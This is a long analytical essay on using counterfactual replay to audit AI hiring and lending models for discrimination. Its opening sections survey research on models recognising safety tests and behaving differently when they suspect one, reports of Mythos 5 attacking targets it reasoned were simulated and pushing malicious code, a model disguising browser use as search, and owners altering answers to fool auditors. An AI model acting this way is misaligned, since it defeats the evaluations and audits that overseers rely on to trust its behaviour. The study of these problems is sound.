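In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. When a test transcript was paired at random with a real one, the test had the higher score 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.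 Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models are catching up with American ones after showing almost no test recognition a few months earlier.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. They assume the models answered honestly, but did not test this. The wording of the question also matters. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but usually did when asked where it came from.

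In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none. The researchers also recorded how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model that raised the possibility often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

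Newer models can consider far more often that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports this figure. The test differed from the one in the earlier case study, so the two rates do not measure a trend.

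A rate like this is hard to interpret without the same model's rate in ordinary use. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real coding sessions were tests. The models answered yes about 41% of the time for sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 60% of the time for sessions written by Gemini. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being in a test about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

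### Acting on it

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A fully invariant model could recognise every audit without distorting any of them. The post reports that Anthropic's investigators, using tools that read the model's activations, linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Since the tools in the CHIVE study rarely showed what had caused a behaviour, the 43% is also uncertain as a measure of influence.

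A more direct method is to tell the model that it is in a test and measure what changes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied handled these situations correctly less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. An agent's behavior in a test may therefore depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it notices the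 test.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and tested the effect of adding one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line identifies the task as part of a benchmark and also names what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

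In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes another experiment, in which researchers edited what a model had written about being tested. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed such passages from the model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted similar passages from other transcripts. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. One possible reason is that the model still recognised the test after the researchers had deleted the words.

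Good behaviour in a test can therefore be less reassuring when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), for example, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of training or because they recognised the test. Recognising a test does not necessarily excuse bad behaviour, however. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated, but also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

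### Replaying real cases

One remedy is to use real cases instead of invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recorded conversations with an older model, removing the last answer and having a new model write a replacement. This changes the model and keeps the input, the reverse of counterfactual replay, but both methods need reruns that resemble real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional evaluations.

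Realistic inputs are not enough if the conditions of the replay differ from those of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used replays in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2.

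To find the source of such forecasting errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come mainly from the replay conditions. These conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

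An investigator can run the same check on the bank's loan model. Suppose the bank refused 420 of 1,000 past applicants, and rerunning each file once, unchanged, produces 330 refusals. By chance alone, the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of at most about 22, so a difference of 90 is very unlikely to be luck. The model, its instructions or the surrounding software must have changed, so the effect of a 14-month employment gap, as measured on this system, may not apply to the original decisions.

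For agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the results of the agents' tool calls. When a judge compared real and simulated runs, the simulated run initially passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, the code the agent had been working on and a database of earlier tool results, the figure rose to 49.5%, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

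Researchers outside a company usually lack its records, so OpenAI also tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With either source, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Correspondence experiments keep human employers from behaving differently because they are being tested. Researchers send fictitious applications through the usual channel, so a recruiter has no reason to suspect a test. They cannot check whether she does suspect one without alerting her, but they can ask a stored model in a separate run whether the application looks like a test, without affecting the decision runs.

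### What an edit can give away

A real file becomes partly artificial as soon as someone edits it. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment in which the model performs it. They ran real programming tasks from their own institute in a simulated environment. When models saw a transcript from one of these runs beside a real one and had to pick the test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still easily spot the sabotage scenarios, largely because those tasks were unusually sensitive. Screening Jamal Jones's application is the model's normal work, so the task should not arouse suspicion, but a clumsy edit to his file could.

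Text from another model can still affect how a model judges a conversation after part of it has been replaced. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new text from the judging model, but the judges still rated conversations from some model families as more test-like than others. Some of the difference evidently came from the earlier messages or the users' requests. A counterfactual replay normally gives a model its own earlier text, which avoids this problem unless a person or another model wrote the edit.

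An investigator can test for such side effects with a placebo edit. If the main edit changes the name Jamal Jones to Brendan Miller, the placebo edit can change it to another distinctively Black name in the same places. Any change in the decision rate after the placebo edit would have to come from the editing or from a quirk of one of the names.

The investigator can also vary how realistic the test looks, along with the name. Suppose the model rejects Jones in 70% of runs and Miller in 60% when the file looks ordinary, but Jones in 62% and Miller in 61% when the prompt includes a statement that this is a test for racial bias. The effect of the name falls from 10 points to 1, so an audit that the model recognised as a test would have missed most of it. Detecting this 9-point difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 900 runs of each of the four versions, compared with 350 per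 version to detect the 10-point effect of the name in the ordinary file. If the effect of the name stays the same, that is evidence that an explicit warning does not alter it, though the model may have recognised the ordinary-looking file as a test too.

### When the owner conceals bias

An auditor also has to know that the system under test is the one that made the decisions. An employer with a biased model could alter some of the model's answers during an audit or substitute a fairer one. The auditor may need the owner's cooperation even to get access to the system. Paul Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

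Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, worked out what an auditor can still establish when the owner alters answers. The auditor chooses which applications to submit and sees only the responses. For two groups *i* and *j*, the quantity of interest is the difference in their average outcomes:

μ(*i*, *j*) = E[*h*(*X*) | *X* in group *i*] − E[*h*(*X*) | *X* in group *j*]

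Here *X* is an application and *h*(*X*) is the model's answer, such as 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. If the model invites 30% of group *i* and 25% of group *j*, the difference is 5 percentage points in favour of group *i*. With more than two groups, auditors look for the largest such difference.

In this theory, the owner knows the auditor's questions so far and current estimate of the gap, and may alter answers to make the gap look smaller. Ajarra and Basu show that the auditor can still estimate the gap reliably by asking more questions, as long as the probability of altering each answer stays below one half.

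A simpler case shows why one half is the limit. Suppose an auditor repeats a yes-or-no question whose true answer is fixed, and each reply has a 40% chance of being false, whatever the earlier replies were. The majority of 101 replies is then right about 98% of the time. If the chance of a false reply is 50%, the replies contain no information about the true answer, however many the auditor collects.

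The guarantee does not cover an owner who replaces the whole system, since the replacement's answers need not depend on the original. The theory also assumes that the model is a fixed rule from a known family, which poorly describes a language model that samples its answers.

Companies may refuse an audit because they fear that answering enough questions would let an outsider copy their model. Ajarra and Basu's experiments weaken this reason, because the auditor could estimate the gap accurately while several different models still fit the answers.

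An auditor needs evidence from outside the audit to check whether the tested system behaves like the one in use. Rejected applicants may still have their letters, and the auditor can check whether rerunning their files produces similar rates of refusal. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a software update, and a match does not prove that the systems are identical. The auditor can also send matched fictitious applications through the employer's ordinary website, as researchers do with human recruiters. This tests the system in use directly, but produces only one answer per application. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because its written output may not show that it has recognised a test.

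### Applicants who adapt

Applicants may also respond to the results of a replay. If the loan applicant learns that her missed credit-card payment counted against her and starts paying on time, she becomes a safer borrower. If she learns that her employment gap raised the refusal rate from 42% to 72%, she might describe those 14 months as freelance work, which would improve her file without changing her finances.

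Replay cannot distinguish these responses because it changes only the applicant's file. The gap had a 30-point effect in replay, so an applicant could expect to gain 30 points by hiding it and changing nothing else.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of them have employment gaps. If they all received loans, 10% of those with gaps would default, compared with 5% of the others. If nobody hides a gap, 800 files show none, and 40 of those applicants would default. If half of the people with gaps hide them, 900 files show none, and 50 of those applicants, or 5.6%, would default. If everyone with a gap hides it, the bank can no longer use gaps to predict defaults. It may then demand payslips or change its model, and rerunning last year's files will no longer show how it treats new applicants.

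How much this matters depends on the factor. A bank can check an applicant's income against documents, so learning that £15,000 more would secure the loan is of little use to someone who does not earn it. Wording is much easier to change. An applicant who knew that Grok 3 rewarded meaningless finance terms, as it did in Webster's hiring audit, could have added some in minutes. A name is no evidence of how well someone would do the job, so an employer loses no relevant information if Jones applies under his initials.

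Applicants also adapt to human recruiters, for example by rehearsing answers to common interview questions. But they rarely know how much a given change would help with a particular recruiter. With a model, rerunning it with changed inputs can measure this, and many employers may use the same model. The explanation of an earlier refusal remains valid, because the applicant wrote the application before anyone had published the result.

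## Whether changing one attribute can reveal discrimination

Suppose an investigator reruns the model that rejected Jamal Jones, both on his original file and on a copy that differs only in the name, Brendan Miller, and nothing in the copy suggests a test. If the model rejects Jones in 70% of runs and Miller in 60%, the name affects the decision. That does not settle whether the difference amounts to racial discrimination, and a difference of zero would not prove that the employer treats Black applicants fairly.

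### Race as more than a name

The name test is meant to measure discrimination by comparing two applicants who are identical except for race and attributing any difference in treatment to race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no such pair can exist. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up and gets a free newspaper from a shop. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories, and skin colour and names are only the signs by which people recognise them. Isolating race from all this would be like isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after taking away both countries' languages, institutions and history.

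The same qualification can therefore mean different things on two résumés. Suppose researchers give a Black applicant and a white applicant each a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large differences in average school quality between Black and white neighbourhoods, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. Researchers could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but employers might then make other assumptions about him. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no choice is neutral, so researchers have to rely on their knowledge of society and their view of what is fair.

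She also denies that a difference in treatment is enough to establish discrimination. An experiment could detect that an employer dislikes freckles, but most people would call this arbitrary, not comparable to racism. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay on her argument, points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan compared Greg with Jamal, not Katie with Claire. They chose names that stand for groups with very different histories, and readers need to know those histories to recognise the result as discrimination.

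Many researchers reply that they are measuring the effect of perceived race, which they can change by changing a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (2024) that perceiving someone's race affects how people interpret everything else about them. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two men, one Black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black man there but wonder what the white man was doing, so giving both files the same location can make them differ in how unusual each man's presence seems.

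The usual formula for the average effect of perceived race hides this. With *D* for perceived race (*b* for Black, *w* for white), *X* for the rest of the file and *Y* for the decision, it is:

E[*Y*(*D* = *b*, *X* = *x*) − *Y*(*D* = *w*, *X* = *x*)]

The formula treats the rest of the file as the same, *x*, in both cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace *X* with *DX*. The comparison would then be between *bx*, an arrest record as the prosecutor reads it for a Black person, and *wx*, the same record as the prosecutor reads it for a white person.

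Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study in which prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when the charges and the number of earlier arrests were the same. The researchers concluded that perceived race had little effect. But a clean record may be stronger evidence of good conduct for someone who has faced a higher risk of arrest all his life. Equal charging rates are therefore evidence of fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to ignore that difference in risk. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who run such experiments, which they do not oppose, to state and defend their views of what race is and what treatment is fair.

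### What the name test still measures

The objection doesn't change the measured 10-point difference in refusal rates. If the model gives less weight to Jones's diploma because of his name, the difference already includes that. It is the total effect of the name in this file, and the dispute is over whether to call it the effect of race.

With a model, an investigator can also check whether the name changes how much a qualification helps an applicant. The investigator runs four versions of the file, with and without the diploma under each name. If the diploma raises the invitation rate by 12 percentage points for Miller and 5 for Jones, the model gives it less weight under Jones's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could observe such a difference only across many employers.

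*Testing discrimination in practice* interprets such experiments modestly, as tests of blindness, meaning whether a decision-maker directly uses a sensitive attribute such as race. Even this requires researchers to decide what counts as part of race. The researchers behind the car study, for example, did not try to remove differences in accent between the testers. One defence is that accent is part of how people understand race, so removing it would remove some of what the study was meant to measure. The more features researchers hold constant, the narrower their idea of race becomes, so their result is arguably a lower bound on discrimination.

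Kohler-Hausmann calls these studies "important and valuable". She thinks they are persuasive because most people agree that, in the situations the researchers set up, applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. She disagrees with the experimenters mainly about why their results count as evidence.

Other philosophers think race can be a cause. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race to the colour red. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one. An object can't change from red to blue without changing its shade, but its redness still causes the bird to peck. Red is a less detailed description of crimson. The philosophers likewise treat race as a higher-level description of many features, such as ancestry, appearance, name and social position, so changing a person's race means changing some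 of these features.

For a name swap to measure the effect of race, two differences then have to be equal:

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

Here "do" means setting something to a chosen value, and the two résumés differ only in the name. The equation holds if changing the name has the same effect as changing race in any other way, just as the bird must respond the same way to every shade of red. Mossé and colleagues accept that this assumption may be false, and that people still have to judge which comparison matters morally. Their framework makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

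An auditor could partly check the assumption that race has a single effect by rerunning decisions with different signals of race changed. If changing the name moves the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and replacing membership of a Black professional association with membership of a similar general association moves it by 2, the effect of race has no single value in that model. The auditor should then report the two effects separately.

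Some audits build the moral judgment into their definitions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) divides each file into features that are relevant to the decision and features that are irrelevant, and requires the answer to stay the same when only irrelevant ones change. To allow for chance and trivial wording, it compares the rate of changed answers with a baseline of about 5%, measured on 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Its irrelevant features include names, race and the source of a credential, though many employers would say that it matters which university awarded a degree. Showing that an answer depends on the university does not settle whether the university should count as irrelevant.

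*Testing discrimination in practice* describes another design, which avoids the question of what a white Jamal Jones would be like. A journal editor could randomly send some papers to reviewers who see the authors' names and others to reviewers who do not. The authors and papers are real, and only the procedure changes. An employer could run all its past applications through the model with and without names, and compare how the invitation rates of Black and white applicants change. The result would apply to actual applicants but cover only the effect of their names.

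### The health-care algorithm

A decision can also disadvantage a group without using any direct sign of membership. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm of a kind that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm affected millions of patients. This is the study behind Mullainathan's remark that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

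Among patients to whom the algorithm had given the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. An algorithm could therefore predict costs correctly and still underestimate how much help Black patients needed.

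Rerunning a decision with only race changed can miss discrimination, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a program predicts a patient's costs next year from this year's costs and does not use race. Two patients have equally severe diabetes. The white patient's care cost $9,000, and the Black patient's cost $6,000 because he had trouble getting appointments. The program gives the Black patient a lower score. Adding a race field to his record and changing it from Black to white has no effect. Raising his costs to $9,000 does raise his score, as expected of a program that predicts costs, but it does not show that $6,000 understates his illness. Finding that out requires comparing scores with the health of real patients in each racial group.

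The employer's model could have the same fault. Suppose the employer instructs it to favour applicants who resemble the firm's best-paid staff, and the firm has long underpaid its Black employees. The model might reject Jones as often as Miller, even though the standard it applies to both perpetuates the old discrimination.

### Neighbourhoods and other proxies

In the health-care case, the problem was the target of the prediction. An input can also act as a proxy, carrying information about race even when the model ignores names. Correspondence experiments normally miss this because matched résumés hold features such as the neighbourhood constant. *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that these experiments probably underestimate how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which tests how language models simulate different groups' susceptibility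 to misinformation, similarly warns that a model that rarely changes its answer when a demographic label changes may still be unfair, because other inputs can carry demographic information.

Replay can measure the effect of a proxy once someone suspects it. Suppose changing an applicant's address to a certain district lowers the invitation rate by 10 percentage points, whatever the name. If 60% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants live there, the address alone produces a racial gap of:

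(0.60 − 0.10) × 10 = 5 percentage points

The 10 points come from rerunning the model, but the two percentages have to come from data on real applicants. Rerunning the model also cannot show whether the employer has a good reason to use the address. If the job requires someone to arrive within 20 minutes of a call, distance may be relevant, and evidence of how quickly employees from that district arrive could confirm this.

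### Edited files that describe nobody

Some edits produce people who could not exist. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that software that searches for ways to reverse a decision often treats each input as independent of the others. It might recommend that a patient gain weight and lower their body mass index. This is impossible for an adult whose height stays the same, because the index is weight divided by height squared.

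Another of their examples is a 65-year-old who would have received a loan if he had been five to ten years younger. He cannot make himself younger, but 57-year-old borrowers exist, so the comparison can still reveal whether his age counted against him. But the edited file has to be coherent. If an investigator changes his age to 57 and leaves 45 years of employment in the file, it implies that he started work at 12. A language model may treat the file as mistaken or fraudulent. A simpler scoring program will calculate a score anyway, although its training data probably contained no such combination. Either way, the result may be poor evidence of how the bank treats 57-year-olds.

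Changing one attribute can produce a file that describes a rare, but not impossible, kind of person. If Jones studied at Howard, a historically Black university, changing only his name creates a file that looks like a white Howard graduate's. Mossé and colleagues point out that the university does not have the same social meaning for white graduates. Changing the university as well makes the file more typical but also changes his education. An investigator can run both versions, report the results separately, and check how many past applications resemble each edited file.

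Even a realistic edit does not show how Jones's life would have gone if he had been white. He might have lived elsewhere, attended a different school and had different jobs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore describes a changed answer as evidence of influence within the model, not of causation in the world. Such evidence can establish what the employer's model did with his application, but not how much earlier discrimination had affected what he could put in it.

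### Causes and justifying reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that common explanations of AI decisions often fail to give the actual grounds. They mainly criticize SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its answers. They imagine a law school that admits students using a complex model of test scores and college grades. A straight-line approximation works well for average applicants. But for an applicant with a test score of 175, it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, when the real model requires at least 3.4.

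They compare such explanations to those of a court clerk who looks for patterns in a judge's parole decisions. Everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, so the clerk tells a rejected prisoner that he was denied parole because he lacked one. The clerk does not know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue shirt, an explanation based on shirts would have fit the decisions equally well.

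This criticism does not apply to replay in the same way, because replay runs the original model. If a model had made the parole decision, someone could add the diploma to the prisoner's file and see whether the decision changed. Babic and Cohen say they do not oppose letting people run a model on hypothetical inputs, though they expect limited benefits. They prefer simple models whose rules anyone can read, unless there is evidence that a more complex one is more suitable.

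Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a change that would reverse a decision may not reveal the main reason for it, and this problem does affect replay. The 65-year-old might also have received the loan if he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year, but if his age counted most in the decision, a bank that mentions only the debt hides the main reason.

Their example of an apartment fire shows why a true counterfactual may also not identify who is responsible. The fire spread because the developer had used flammable materials that broke safety rules. It would also have been contained if the tenants had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountains. Nobody would blame the tenants, because blame requires a standard of conduct as well as a cause, and they had no duty to take these precautions.

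The reason that would justify a decision may not be what caused it. Babic and Cohen discuss the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's view that a bank mainly owes a rejected applicant reasons that the community's rules accept, such as a low credit score, even if something else caused the refusal. They reply with the case of a racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be an acceptable reason for any single sentence, but this judge never applies it to white defendants. Applying Hadfield's standard to one case at a time could miss this discrimination. If a model behaved this way, replay could reveal it by changing the defendant's race and checking whether the sentence and the stated reason change too.

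The argument for relying on replay is that courts often ask the same kind of question. In a 2020 passage that Mossé and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court described its test for job discrimination as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". So if the decision about Jones depends on his name, that dependence could matter legally even if philosophers disagree about whether it is an effect of race.

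In Kohler-Hausmann's example of Harvard's admissions, an expert for the students suing the university estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 36% if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than 95% if it had treated him as African-American. She argues that even if these figures are right, they do not settle whether the policy was wrong. People who accept the figures could still disagree about whether the policy treated Asian-American applicants unfairly or responded fairly to the disadvantages that Black applicants face.

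### What replay can answer about Jones's application

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the model's decision depend on his name? | Replay with several names for each group |
| Does the model value his diploma less under a Black name? | Replay with and without the diploma, under each name |
| Does his address affect the decision? | Replay with other addresses and a coherent file |
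| Does using addresses disadvantage Black applicants as a group? | Replay, plus data on where applicants live |
| Does the model aim at the right target, such as good work instead of resemblance to well-paid staff? | Comparison of its decisions with later performance, group by group |
| Did earlier discrimination limit what he could put in his application? | Evidence about his schools, past employers and neighbourhood |
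| Is the employer entitled to use a factor that affects the decision? | Evidence that the factor matters for the job, and a legal or moral standard |

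## Whether rerunning makes AI more accountable than human judgment

Accountability means being able to establish whether a decision met the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. In Jamal Jones's case, that requires finding out what caused his rejection, judging that cause against a legal or moral standard, and, if the decision fell short, having someone answer for it and correct it. Counterfactual replay helps a great deal with finding the cause and checking a correction, but it does not supply the standard and cannot make anyone answer for the decision.

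### Finding the cause

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue that the law does not require a full account of how a brain or a model produced a decision. If it did, replay would be of little use in court. Their group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists reviewed when American law makes people explain themselves, and found little consistency. A judge sentencing a criminal defendant must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of how it arrived at the design.

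The content of the required explanations varies less. According to the group, a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Replay can help answer all of these questions about a model. For example, to explain why two similar applicants got different results, an investigator can replace details in one applicant's file with the other's until the decision rate changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such tests do not reveal the system's internal workings, which eases companies' worries about trade secrets.

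People also have an advantage, because a recruiter can explain a decision months later even if nobody planned for the question. Her explanation may be inaccurate or shaped by social pressure. An AI system is reproducible and isn't subject to that pressure, but a later investigation depends on someone having already stored what it needs. Without those records, the model's decision may be impossible to reconstruct.

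Replay could also help Jones with the burden of proof. In most American discrimination cases, the person complaining has to produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side must offer a competing explanation. In employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group can be enough to meet that requirement. One rejected applicant rarely has such statistics about a recruiter. Replay could give Jones evidence about his own file, but he may need to start a case before he can access the model.

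Kleinberg and colleagues add that investigators can examine the human choices behind an algorithm as well as its decisions. Someone who builds a screening algorithm for salespeople has to specify what it should predict, such as revenue, and a court can ask whether that was a reasonable choice. A manager who hires by instinct never has to specify this. Language models offer less of this advantage, because an employer may tell a general-purpose model only to find "strong candidates", which leaves the standard almost as vague as the manager's.

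### Answering for the decision

A model cannot pay damages or be fired, so the people and companies behind it have to answer for what it does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want AI systems to be capable of explanation wherever the law would require one from a person, partly so that decision-makers cannot use software to avoid accountability. Jones may face several companies that blame one another. One trained the model, another may have built it into a hiring product, and the employer wrote the instructions and chose to rely on the result.

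Replay can help separate the effect of the employer's instructions from that of the model. Suppose the model rejects Jones 10 percentage points more often than Brendan Miller under the employer's instructions, but only 1 point more often under neutral ones. The instructions then account for most of the gap, as company details did in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. If the gap stays at 10 points under neutral instructions, the model is the likelier source. But finding the source does not settle who is to blame, because an employer that knew about a gap and kept using the model may be responsible for a flaw it did not create.

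A human decision-maker can also commit to a reason. Peters (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* that people who explain a decision often then regulate their own behaviour to fit the explanation. If a recruiter says she rejected Jones because he had less than two years' experience, her colleagues can hold her to that rule for the next applicant. A model's explanation normally has no effect on its next run. The employer can write the two-year rule into the prompt and rerun the model to check whether it follows the rule, but the commitment is then the employer's.

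The human advantage applies mostly to later decisions. A recruiter who follows her stated rule from now on may still have been wrong about why she rejected Jones. People in the experiment with switched photographs likewise explained choices they had never made.

A biased model can also affect far more people than a biased recruiter. If a model with a 2-point gap screens 100,000 applications from the disadvantaged group, about 2,000 people lose an interview. An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter may do better with a different recruiter elsewhere, but someone whose prospective employers all use the same model may face the same flaw each time. However, a repeated flaw is easier to measure, and one investigation can help everyone the flaw affected.

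In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to a common use of counterfactuals in government, telling people what they would have to change to get a better decision. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, perhaps by quitting alcohol or moving house. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to comply, and the explanation would not help them judge whether the demand was justified. It gives parents more power to get what they want, but it also increases the state's power over how they live and treats them as the source of the problem.

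A test of Jones's name looks for a fault in the decision instead of in the applicant. Pamuk's criticism still applies if the employer chooses which changes to report and leaves out the name. She wants officials to justify the whole system publicly, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens have set through politics. Replay can provide some facts for that debate, such as how much an address affects decisions, but citizens still have to decide what is acceptable.

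### Whether to demand more of a model than of a person

Some philosophers object that demanding explanations from AI applies a double standard. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes London's version of this objection, which draws on medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked. London argues that if an opaque system diagnoses diseases more accurately than an explainable one, insisting on the explainable one harms patients to satisfy a standard that medicine itself does not meet.

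Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue more generally, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that people should not require a deeper account from an algorithm than they do from one another. People usually accept each other's simplified reasons without asking what happened in the brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms. Peters's point about commitment is another reply, because if people tend to live up to the reasons they give, those reasons are worth more than a model's.

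Buijsman also challenges London on his own terms. The final decision is what matters to patients, and an accurate system improves it only if people use the system well. Buijsman cites research showing that they often do not.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI to a similar standard as people for now, but their reasoning could justify asking more of some models. They note that explanations take time and effort, which society weighs against the benefit. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more, do not. Detecting a 10-point effect of a name takes about 700 runs of a model, and similar tests on a sample of files would show how it treats applicants in general. An employer could not get the same information about a recruiter, however much effort it made. An employer that can easily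 test its model therefore has less excuse for not knowing about a bias, even if the same principle applies to AI and people.

If only employers that use models have to test for discrimination by rerunning decisions, some may go back to human screening, where discrimination is harder to find. Holding all employers responsible for unequal results, whether they screen with models or people, would reduce the incentive to switch.

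### Correcting the decision

Once an employer has found a fault in its model, it can change the instructions or the model, rerun the same files and see whether the gap has closed. It cannot retest a recruiter on the same files after a training course, because she remembers them. Mullainathan's claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people is strongest here. The employer also has to check for new gaps, though. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names, so a model that no longer disadvantages one group may disadvantage another.

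Remedying the harm to past applicants is harder. Suppose the model rejected 700 of 1,000 people in Jones's position, and the corrected model would reject 600. The fault led to a net 100 extra rejections, but the two rates do not show which applicants it harmed. The employer could have a person review all 700 rejections. That is expensive, but it covers everyone the fault harmed, and the reviewer can ask applicants about circumstances missing from their files.

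### When a person acts on a model's advice

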